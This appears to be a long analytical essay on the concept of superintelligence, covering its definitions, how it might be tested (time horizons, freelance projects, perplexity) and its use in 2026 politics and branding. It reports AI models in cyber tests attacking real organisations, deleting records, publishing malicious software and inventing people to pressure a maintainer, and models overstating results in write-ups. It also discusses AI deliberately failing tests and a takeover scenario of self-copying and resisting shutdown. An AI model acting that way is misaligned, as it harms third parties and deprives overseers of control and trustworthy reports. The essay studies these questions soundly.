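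Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but it might not conclude that killing everyone is bad. If its only standard is how many games it wins, killing everyone is bad by that standard only if the program wins fewer games as a result.

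The same applies when a machine considers changing its goal, because it has to judge the alternatives by its current goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will predict that it would make fewer if it switched to protecting ecosystems. It would have a reason to switch only in unusual cases, such as when a more powerful machine offered it a large number of paperclips to do so.

Häggström, a mathematician, concedes that this reply fails if three disputed claims about ethics are all true: that there are objective moral facts, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who learns them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true but can't rule it out, and concludes that the possibility reduces the risk without removing it. Even if they are all true, people might not be safe, since the moral facts might not favour keeping humans around.

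Häggström's argument seems stronger. If ethics is a domain of interest, Bostrom's definition implies that a superintelligence would be excellent at moral reasoning, but people can reason well about ethics and still act immorally. Even if both sides stopped using the word "intelligence", they would still disagree about whether a machine that could plan its way round human opposition would come to care about the people in its way. They are closer on the practical danger, because Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

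### Danger depends on the defences

In Benthall's summary of Bostrom's argument, a system gains a decisive advantage if it is intelligent enough relative to other intelligent systems. How intelligent it must be therefore depends on the systems it faces, and the same system could cause a catastrophe against weak opponents but not against strong ones.

A system that fell short of superintelligence might still take over, because it would have to outwit only the people who noticed in time and worked together against it, not all of humanity. Dictators have taken over countries without being much cleverer than everyone around them. A far more capable system, though, might stay contained if it had no network access and could act only through people who checked all its requests. Sotos adds that even a superintelligence with a perfect plan might have to wait for physical equipment, and that people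 could use the delay to stop it.

According to Sotos, Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence might be as far above us as we are above beetles, and so could foresee and evade every defence. Sotos answers that intellect isn't everything, since snakes bite about five million people a year and kill a hundred thousand of them. But snakes haven't stopped humans from dominating the planet, so the example suggests only that people could hurt a superintelligence, not control it. At some level of ability, perhaps no realistic defence would work.

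A definition of superintelligence isn't enough by itself to identify the point at which AI becomes dangerous, because that point changes whenever someone repairs a network or connects a power station to the internet. Newer terms such as "takeover-capable AI" and "overwhelming superintelligence" are meant to include in the name a comparison between the AI and whoever opposes it.

In 2026, models that fell well short of any strict definition of superintelligence attacked real organisations. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and deleted records. Another published malicious software that 15 systems installed.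 In each incident, a single copy of a model recklessly pursued the task it had been given.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those runs involved one model, Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

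In October, AISI (2026) said that the incident had caused no real-world harm. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in later simulations the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people.

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and the testers had set hacking tasks with the usual safeguards turned off. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In several of its own cases, AISI thought only human vigilance had stopped the attempt from succeeding. But the deleted records show that a model can do real damage without reaching any threshold of general ability.

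### Four scenarios in two vocabularies

The following table describes four possible catastrophes, first with the word "superintelligence" and then by naming capabilities, a route and defences.

| Scenario | With the word | Without the word |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a pathogen | "A superintelligence could create a plague." | "A model could give a malicious person expert help that they lack. Checks on customers, secure laboratories and early detection of outbreaks stand in the way." |
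| A large cyberattack | "A superintelligence could shut down the banks." | "Many copies of a model could exploit flaws in banks' software faster than the banks can repair them. Backups would limit the damage." |
| Gradual loss of influence | "Superintelligence could take decisions out of human hands." | "Companies and governments could delegate to thousands of moderately capable systems until people can no longer take the decisions back. Laws that reserve some decisions for people would slow this." |
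| Takeover by one system | "A superintelligence could escape and seize power." | "A system could copy itself to outside computers, acquire money and helpers, and resist shutdown. Monitoring and computer security might stop it." |

For the pathogen, the description without the word is clearly better. It identifies the people who could do something about the danger, and it doesn't suggest that they can wait. Biological misuse is already one of seven kinds of harm covered in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In Bostrom's version, a superintelligence designs the microbe itself and tricks people into helping. Looking for malicious customers would work less well against that, since the helpers might have no bad intentions. But one can explain this difference without the word.

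We can also analyze the cyberattack without the word "superintelligence". The outcome depends on whether attackers can exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them, and both sides can use the same model. In November 2025, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Defenders who treated superintelligence as the warning sign would have had no warning of that attack.

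Gradual loss of human influence is hard to describe in terms of either superintelligence or dangerous capabilities. It could happen without any single system being superintelligent, so someone watching for a superintelligence might see nothing unusual. One could count all the systems together as one superintelligence, as DeepMind's researchers do with millions of copies, but that would obscure the important question of whether the systems act together. Testing for dangerous capabilities could also miss the problem, because every system might pass every test. People would do better to track how many decisions they have handed over to AI and whether they could still take them back.

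The word "superintelligence" is most useful for describing how a single system could take over. The description without it lists steps that people have already thought of, and a developer who blocks all of them is protected only against those steps. One could add a warning that the system may find other steps, because it is better than people at finding them. That warning doesn't use the word, so a sceptic can still call the word redundant. But the warning applies Good's and Bostrom's idea to strategy, and a threat model without it would omit much of what makes a superintelligent opponent frightening.

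## Can superintelligence be tested for?

Developers who worry that an AI system might out-plan its overseers need to know whether the model they have just trained could do so, and the usual way to find out is to test it. Superintelligence is defined as performance "far" beyond people's at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, and both phrases make it harder to test for than most abilities.

### What a test of a broad ability needs

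The driving test shows what any test of a broad ability needs. An examiner can't watch a learner on every road, so the learner drives on a sample of them. The examiner compares the learner with a competent driver and allows some margin, which in Britain is fifteen minor faults. The test also fixes the conditions by requiring the learner to drive in real traffic without help. Finally, there must be some reason to think that people who pass will still drive safely next month, on other roads and without an examiner.

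Psychologists call this last requirement construct validity, the extent to which a score reflects the ability that testers want to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Testers can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly and compare it with a score, so they have to argue from indirect evidence. If the driving test measures driving ability, people who pass should have fewer accidents than people who fail, and memorising the examiner's usual route shouldn't help anyone pass by much.

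### Where the definition gets in the way

It is hard to test an AI on a representative sample of "virtually all cognitive tasks" because nobody has a complete list of them. If there were a list, a perfect score on 300 randomly chosen tasks would be good evidence that the AI can do at least 99% of the list, since an AI that fails 1% of it has only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. In practice, testers tend to choose tasks that are short and easy to mark. An AI could pass them all and still fail at work that nobody knows how to turn into a test.

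Human baselines become expensive as tasks get longer. Timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence compares an AI with tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. If 20,000 experts each earned $100,000 a year, one attempt at one problem would cost $20 billion, and the testers would wait a decade for the result. In practice, they would have to guess what the experts could have achieved.

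A large margin over humans is hard to see on a test with a maximum score. If the best person gets 97 out of 100 and a machine gets 100, the machine might be slightly better or far better. Testers can set harder questions if they can still mark the answers, which is possible when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm that a machine has factored a larger one, and a chess program's wins can show that it is better than human players, even if no grandmaster understands its moves.

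A thirty-year economic plan can't be checked against a known answer. A panel of economists could say which of two plans they found more convincing, but if an AI far better than the panel wrote one of them, their preference might mostly reflect its skill at persuasion. Evidence of superhuman ability will therefore come mainly from fields with checkable answers, which are also the fields where developers find it easiest to train AI. The research group Epoch AI found that recent AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up similarly.

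Testers also have to decide how much time, money and help to give the AI, and how hard to try to bring out its best performance. Army doctors knew that some conscripts only pretended they couldn't read the eye chart. An AI that could out-plan its testers might also fail on purpose, if it had a reason to, and they might not notice. A low score is therefore least reassuring for the very systems the tests are meant to detect.

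Construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, is also a problem. AI abilities are uneven, so a machine's score on one kind of task is a weaker guide to its other abilities than a person's score would be. Testers also like to try out a new test on clear cases, as a thermometer maker can use melting ice and boiling water, but they have no undisputed superintelligence to use.

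Showing that a system is not a superintelligence is much easier than showing that it is one. A system that fails at a large share of ordinary tasks, even when performing as well as it can, doesn't meet any definition that requires success at "virtually all" of them.

### Task length as a measure of ability

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, mostly in software. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first estimate how long a human expert takes to do each task. They then run an AI agent on the tasks and fit a logistic curve to its results. One way to write the curve is

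P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here t is the time a task takes a human expert, and b controls how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, if h is 8 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. These hours measure how long a human expert would take, and the agent may finish in minutes.

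In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. This is strong evidence that AI is improving very quickly at self-contained software tasks.

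The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks and METR had few long ones. METR had also guessed, not measured, how long many of the long tasks take humans. It has since added longer tasks, but a more capable model will presumably be able to do nearly all of those too.

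*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

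The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the two across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

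Models also do worse when a task calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so the gap may be closing.

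*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), a more hostile critique, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's work with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimates convert scores on a different capability index into time horizons, so these ratios don't show how far off METR's own measurements are. Still, the gap is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 27-hour horizon can do whatever a researcher does in 27 hours. Real research is messier than a task with a clear goal and a way to check the answer.

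No time horizon marks the start of superintelligence. A one-year horizon would mean that an AI completes half of the tested tasks that take an expert a year, which would be extraordinary but would be little evidence of its skill at diplomacy. The scale also can't include tasks that people can't do at all, because there is no human time to record. Those tasks would best distinguish a superintelligence from an AI that does human work very quickly.

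### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a wider range of work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

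In October 2025 the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects, or about six. By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at a high effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%, according to Anthropic's announcement.

These projects arguably represent real work better than most benchmark tasks do, since somebody paid for them. But they leave out jobs that depend on talking to the client or working in a team, which a test of "virtually all" tasks would need to include. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% also doesn't mean that AI became sixteen times as capable. If many projects are about equally difficult, a modest improvement could let an agent meet the standard on many of them at once.

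The index is a good measure of how much freelance work AI can do. But a perfect score would show only that the AI had matched or beaten the freelancer every time. A system as good as a competent freelancer could get that score, and so could one far better than any freelancer.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested models on an ability that matters more for an intelligence explosion, inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced 15% of the improvement that the human method did, and the one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced 2%.

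Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch AI could compare the write-ups with the measured gains, but a tester who had only the write-ups would have overrated the models. This problem would be more serious for research that takes years to check.

The human baseline was demanding because Epoch AI compared the models with an idea that worked, and researchers try many that don't. Most human researchers might also have failed to match it on the same budget, so the result doesn't show that the models were worse than a typical researcher. The test also covered only one problem, and a model might do much better on another.

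This kind of test also stops working once a model knows about the method it is supposed to invent. Two newer models already knew about the human method, so Epoch AI could no longer test whether they would have invented it. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, which suggests that coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

Unlike the Remote Labor Index, this test can measure performance above the human level. If a model's method achieved three times the human gain, that would be good evidence of superhuman skill at inventing training methods, which is close to the self-amplifying capacity in Chalmers's argument. Testers would still have to find out whether skill in science, strategy or persuasion came with it.

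### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which needs neither human markers nor a list of jobs. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should compare their models by this score. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman suggested it as the measure for their limits on superintelligence. They called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin reports. Under their plan, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

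A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. If the model gave the i-th actual token a probability of pᵢ, its average loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

and its perplexity is e^L. The loss is in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. An average loss of 2.0 nats gives a perplexity of e^2.0, or about 7.4, which means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.9 gives about 6.7, so a lower score is better.

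Predicting text arguably takes general ability. To predict the total at the bottom of an invoice, for example, a model has to add up the items. The text also supplies the correct answers, so testers can still use prediction as a measure after a model surpasses them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that this measure has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

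Perplexity may also give early warning of faster progress. OpenAI published perplexity scores for 13 models on unseen data from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord fears that the acceleration may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of data.

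Perplexity doesn't indicate how an AI's intelligence compares with people's. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict text and found them consistently worse than even relatively small models, such as the smallest version of GPT-3. If perplexity measured intelligence in both people and machines, that model would have been more intelligent than the people who took part. IQ scores are set so that the human average is 100, whereas models passed the only human level on the perplexity scale years ago.

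One could instead look for the perplexity at which models begin to match human experts at other work. However, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexities, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed all the improvements that made GPT-5.2 much more capable. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also predict text about equally well but have capability scores of 127 and 149.

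Such pairs exist because perplexity measures only a model's pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and follow instructions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but objected that as the basis for a limit it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Such a limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

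In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov uses models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress would continue despite a limit on perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as for the best downloadable models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, such a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would be true of them, particularly if a limit led companies to put all their effort into other methods.

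A hypothetical model in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates Kaplan's worry about gaming. The model is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that, but a company could use a subtler method, such as training a model to put a tenth of its probability on nonsense tokens and filtering them out whenever anyone used the model. Every real token would get 90% of its former probability, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss. A model with a loss of 1.9 would then appear slightly worse than one with a loss of 2.0.

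Companies can also get different scores without cheating, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a passage an overall probability of 1/64. A model that divides the passage into three tokens has a perplexity of 4, the cube root of 64, while one that divides it into six has a perplexity of 2, the sixth root. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the loss per character. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared set of test data.

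Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity, though they prefer other ways to slow AI down. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a pause and then use them all at once when it ended. They aren't much troubled that perplexity can't show when to stop, because they already think AI is advancing too fast for people to control. A limit can help slow AI down even if it doesn't measure how far AI exceeds people. But companies that agreed on how well their models may predict text would still have to decide how much more capable than people those models may be.

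### Using the concept to choose tests

Some useful concepts have no test of their own. Doctors can't measure health directly, but the concept helps them decide what to measure. If a patient has normal blood pressure and blood sugar but can't climb the stairs, a doctor will order more tests. Carnap similarly argued in *The Methodological Character of Theoretical Concepts* (1956) that scientists need not define concepts such as the electron in terms of observations, as long as some rules connect the two.

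Because superintelligence involves broad ability, the concept could lead researchers to test whether different abilities improve together. For example, they could check whether models with longer time horizons on software tasks are also better at judging philosophical arguments. If the two abilities turned out to be unrelated, we would have less reason to expect one system to excel at everything.

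Superintelligence also implies a large gap in ability between AI and people, which is a reason to test the people who oversee AI. Researchers could hide known flaws in plans written by increasingly capable models and count how many the overseers find. If the share they found kept falling as the models improved, developers would have some warning before oversight failed completely. A sceptic could propose the same experiment without using the word "superintelligence", but someone who measured only what today's models can do might not think to run it.

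This is a good defence of the concept as a guide for researchers, but it is less useful to a company that has promised not to build a superintelligence until it can control one. The company has to know which test result would make it stop training, and it can't get that from the concept alone.

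## What politicians, lawmakers and companies now mean by the word

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the US government's official name for artificial intelligence. Researchers disagree about how far a machine must outperform people to count as superintelligent, but the order applies the term to anything federal law already calls AI, whether or not it outperforms people.

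### The executive order

Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the idea of renaming AI to July 2025, when Trump told an audience, "I don't like anything that's artificial." Trump floated "supreme intelligence" that December, and in September 2026 he polled his Truth Social followers on several options. "Super" beat "superior" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order cites no other consultation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

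In the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Where the rule applies, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

The order takes its definition from section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives that people have given it. An ordinary spam filter meets this definition, because it predicts whether each message is junk and moves some messages to another folder to keep junk out of the inbox. The filter is therefore Super Intelligence under the order, as is a program that recommends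 films and probably a satnav.

Good and Bostrom used "superintelligence" in a sense that applied to no existing machine, but the word now officially covers millions of machines, most of which are worse than a child at almost everything.

The White House bases its argument for the new name only on the best of these systems. It praises "today's frontier systems" for doing more than imitating or automating parts of human intelligence, and for helping people do what was previously impossible in science and medicine. That may justify a grander name for frontier systems, but it doesn't justify using the same name for simpler systems such as spam filters.

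Judged as an explication, the order achieves very little. Its concept is the legal concept of AI under a new name, so it is equally precise and supports the same predictions. But officials lose a way to ask an important question, which is whether AI might lead to superintelligence. Since September, they would have to ask in a report whether Super Intelligence might lead to superintelligence. The two terms differ on paper only in their capitals and a space, and they sound the same when spoken.

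On November 13, while all flights in the United States were grounded, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether an AI error might be responsible. "We call it 'SI' around here," Mullin answered, adding that one couldn't rule anything out yet. Hendrix thinks Mullin was almost joking, but a listener who knew only the older meaning of "superintelligence" would have thought Mullin was saying that a superintelligence might have been the cause.

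The government also relies on the older meaning when it wants to sound ambitious. Its new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win. But the order's definition is broad enough to include spam filters, so America already has Super Intelligence in that sense. The slogan makes sense only if readers imagine something powerful that nobody has built yet.

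The borrowed definition may be temporary. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a federal definition of SI to be made law, along with possible changes to statutes that mention AI. The 60 days ended on November 28, but no replacement seems to have become public by December 6, when *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition.

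In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the law firm Wiley (2026) expects any new definition to be based on a speech Kratsios gave at the United Nations. Kratsios spoke about economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation. None of this would help anyone decide whether a particular machine is superintelligent.

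### Who is using the new name

Trump's executive order binds only the federal executive branch, and other politicians have declined to follow it. The day after he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that Congress would not start calling AI "SI" next year. He made an exception for frontier language models that have reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". This keeps the older concept of superintelligence as a high bar, but Lieu didn't specify how high, so it is hard to judge which models are close to it. The exception would also leave out a superintelligence that wasn't a language model.

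Trump has called people who use the old term, "AI", "the enemy". Federal agencies have mostly switched to "Super Intelligence", though not consistently. Giella found that the State Department describes its Pax Silica initiative, which concerns the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, and half of the twelve projects from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announcing the change appeared under a menu that still included "Lead the World in AI".

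Other pages have changed completely. A page on AI that the standards agency NIST created in 2017 is now titled *Super intelligence*. An explainer that the space agency NASA first published in 2024 is now Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?*. Both pages introduce ordinary AI rather than the idea in Bostrom's book.

A company may face questions about its SI on a federal form and about its AI on a state form, and must then work out whether the two terms cover the same systems. Dickey expects that they will in some settings but not others. Wiley adds that federal terminology could diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance rules.

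Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the new name more aspirational than accurate. Under the order's definition the name is automatically accurate, so these experts must be judging it by the older meaning. This suggests that the older meaning is still in use, at least among experts. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, likewise described Trump as rebranding AI with "an existing term of art".

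### The word as a brand

Several technology executives immediately adopted the government's term. Hendrix recounts that Elon Musk promised to rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and that Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, defended the change in an interview. But companies had already begun to adapt the word for themselves.

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published a letter promising everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them reach their goals, create things and be better friends. He predicted that people would do most of their computing through devices such as glasses, which can see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. A machine could give much of this help without being better than people at anything, and a capable human assistant already gives some of it.

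Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, uses the word differently from Zuckerberg, whose letter was about something people would want in their glasses. Giella quotes Wang's recent warning that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Nobody has a scale on which a machine could be a thousand times smarter than a person, but Wang evidently means a machine that could escape our control. Meta's customers can't tell from the word alone which of these the company is building.

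Microsoft's version is "humanist superintelligence", which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, described in November 2025 as very advanced AI that always serves people. It would tend to focus on particular problems and fields, with limits on its autonomy. One of his main examples was medical diagnosis. A system that excelled only at diagnosis would not meet Bostrom's definitions, which require superiority across nearly every field, and Sotos would call it a savant.

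Such a system would probably be easier to control, and a hospital would have more use for it than for a machine that was also brilliant at military strategy. But Suleyman includes service to people in the meaning of the phrase, so by definition a humanist superintelligence could never turn against anyone. The machines Microsoft builds might still do so, and the name makes that easier to overlook. Brennan made a similar complaint about an author who built an ideology into the word "democracy".

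In a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan argues more broadly that the idea of superintelligence serves the people who promote it. If God-like AI is inevitable and only a few companies can make it safe, those companies deserve money, influence and lenient treatment. The idea also draws attention away from the harm existing systems already do and toward a future machine.

Some uses of the word "superintelligence" are branding. Zuckerberg announced in a letter that superintelligence was "in sight", and a reader who accepts that will probably worry about being left behind before asking what the product does. The White House website uses the race for Super Intelligence in much the same way. When a company or government talks like this, it helps to ask what the promised system could do, who would control it and what evidence there is that it is coming.

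But an idea can be convenient for its promoters and still be true. Drug companies profit from the true belief that high blood pressure is dangerous. Finding out whether an AI system could outwit its overseers requires studying both. O'Sullivan's charge also fits badly with many of the people who use the word most, because they want governments to forbid what the companies are trying to build.

### What a ban would forbid

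The best-known demand for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in October 2025. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden.

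The demand itself does not define superintelligence, but an introductory paragraph describes the companies' goal as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition and is equally unclear about which tasks count and how large the margin must be.

This vagueness may help a petition. Bannon and Bengio probably would not have agreed on a list of tasks, but they could object to what the companies say they want without one. The vagueness would cause trouble later, when a government had to decide which training runs to stop. Some signatories might then find that they had wanted to ban different things.

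Lawmakers have to be more specific. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which defines "artificial superintelligence" by three characteristics. The AI can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals in open-ended settings, it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and it might be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control. A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to have all three.

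The words "matches" and "most" make this a much lower bar than the Statement's. Under the bill, a machine that was only as good as people at most tasks would be a superintelligence if it had the other two characteristics, though most researchers would call it AGI. Those two characteristics have more to do with why people are worried. An AI that far surpassed the human champions at every game but couldn't act alone or alter itself would not qualify.

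The bill would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems. It would not ban superintelligence, but it would forbid companies to deploy advanced AI systems without taking part in the programme. Part of the programme's job would be to find out how likely dangerous outcomes such as loss of control are, so that Congress could decide what to do.

Giella reports that in the first week of December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. These demands are separate only if superintelligence means something beyond advanced AI. Under the government's new vocabulary, in which "Super Intelligence" covers all AI, Sanders would be asking Congress to ban even spam filters.

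The table applies four of these definitions to the same two cases.

| Source | What counts | A spam filter | The best public models of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's executive order | Whatever federal law already calls AI | Yes | Yes |
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Autonomous AI that at least matches people in most domains and might modify itself to escape control | No | Arguable |
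| Microsoft | Very advanced AI that serves people, often in one field | No | Arguable |

Whether the models count as superintelligence under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is debatable. They can already work alone for long periods, but the best of them still fails at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. An evaluator who counted domains differently could reach a different conclusion. Under Microsoft's definition, the answer depends mainly on whether one believes that the models serve people.

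### A limit that applies before training

A ban on developing superintelligence has to apply before anyone has built it. Otherwise the authorities could only punish a company afterwards, and if supporters of a ban are right about the danger, the authorities might not survive to do so. But even the Hawley–Blumenthal definition describes what a finished system can do. Developers can forecast a model's abilities before they train it, but not reliably enough for a court to convict anyone based on the forecast.

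Lawmakers have therefore turned to a quantity that a developer can calculate in advance, the amount of computing used in training. For a typical language model it is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

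An inspector can estimate the same quantity from the hardware. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity, they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A building that holds them is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a city.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until Trump revoked it in 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also uses 10²⁶ to decide which systems must enter its evaluation programme. It uses its definition of superintelligence only to describe one of the things evaluators should look out for.

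That seems a sensible use of both. The drink-driving limit works similarly, since police can measure the alcohol in a driver's breath before an accident happens. The number on the device isn't what "unfit to drive" means, and some people are unfit to drive below the limit. But without some idea of unfitness, there would be no reason to set the limit at one number rather than another.

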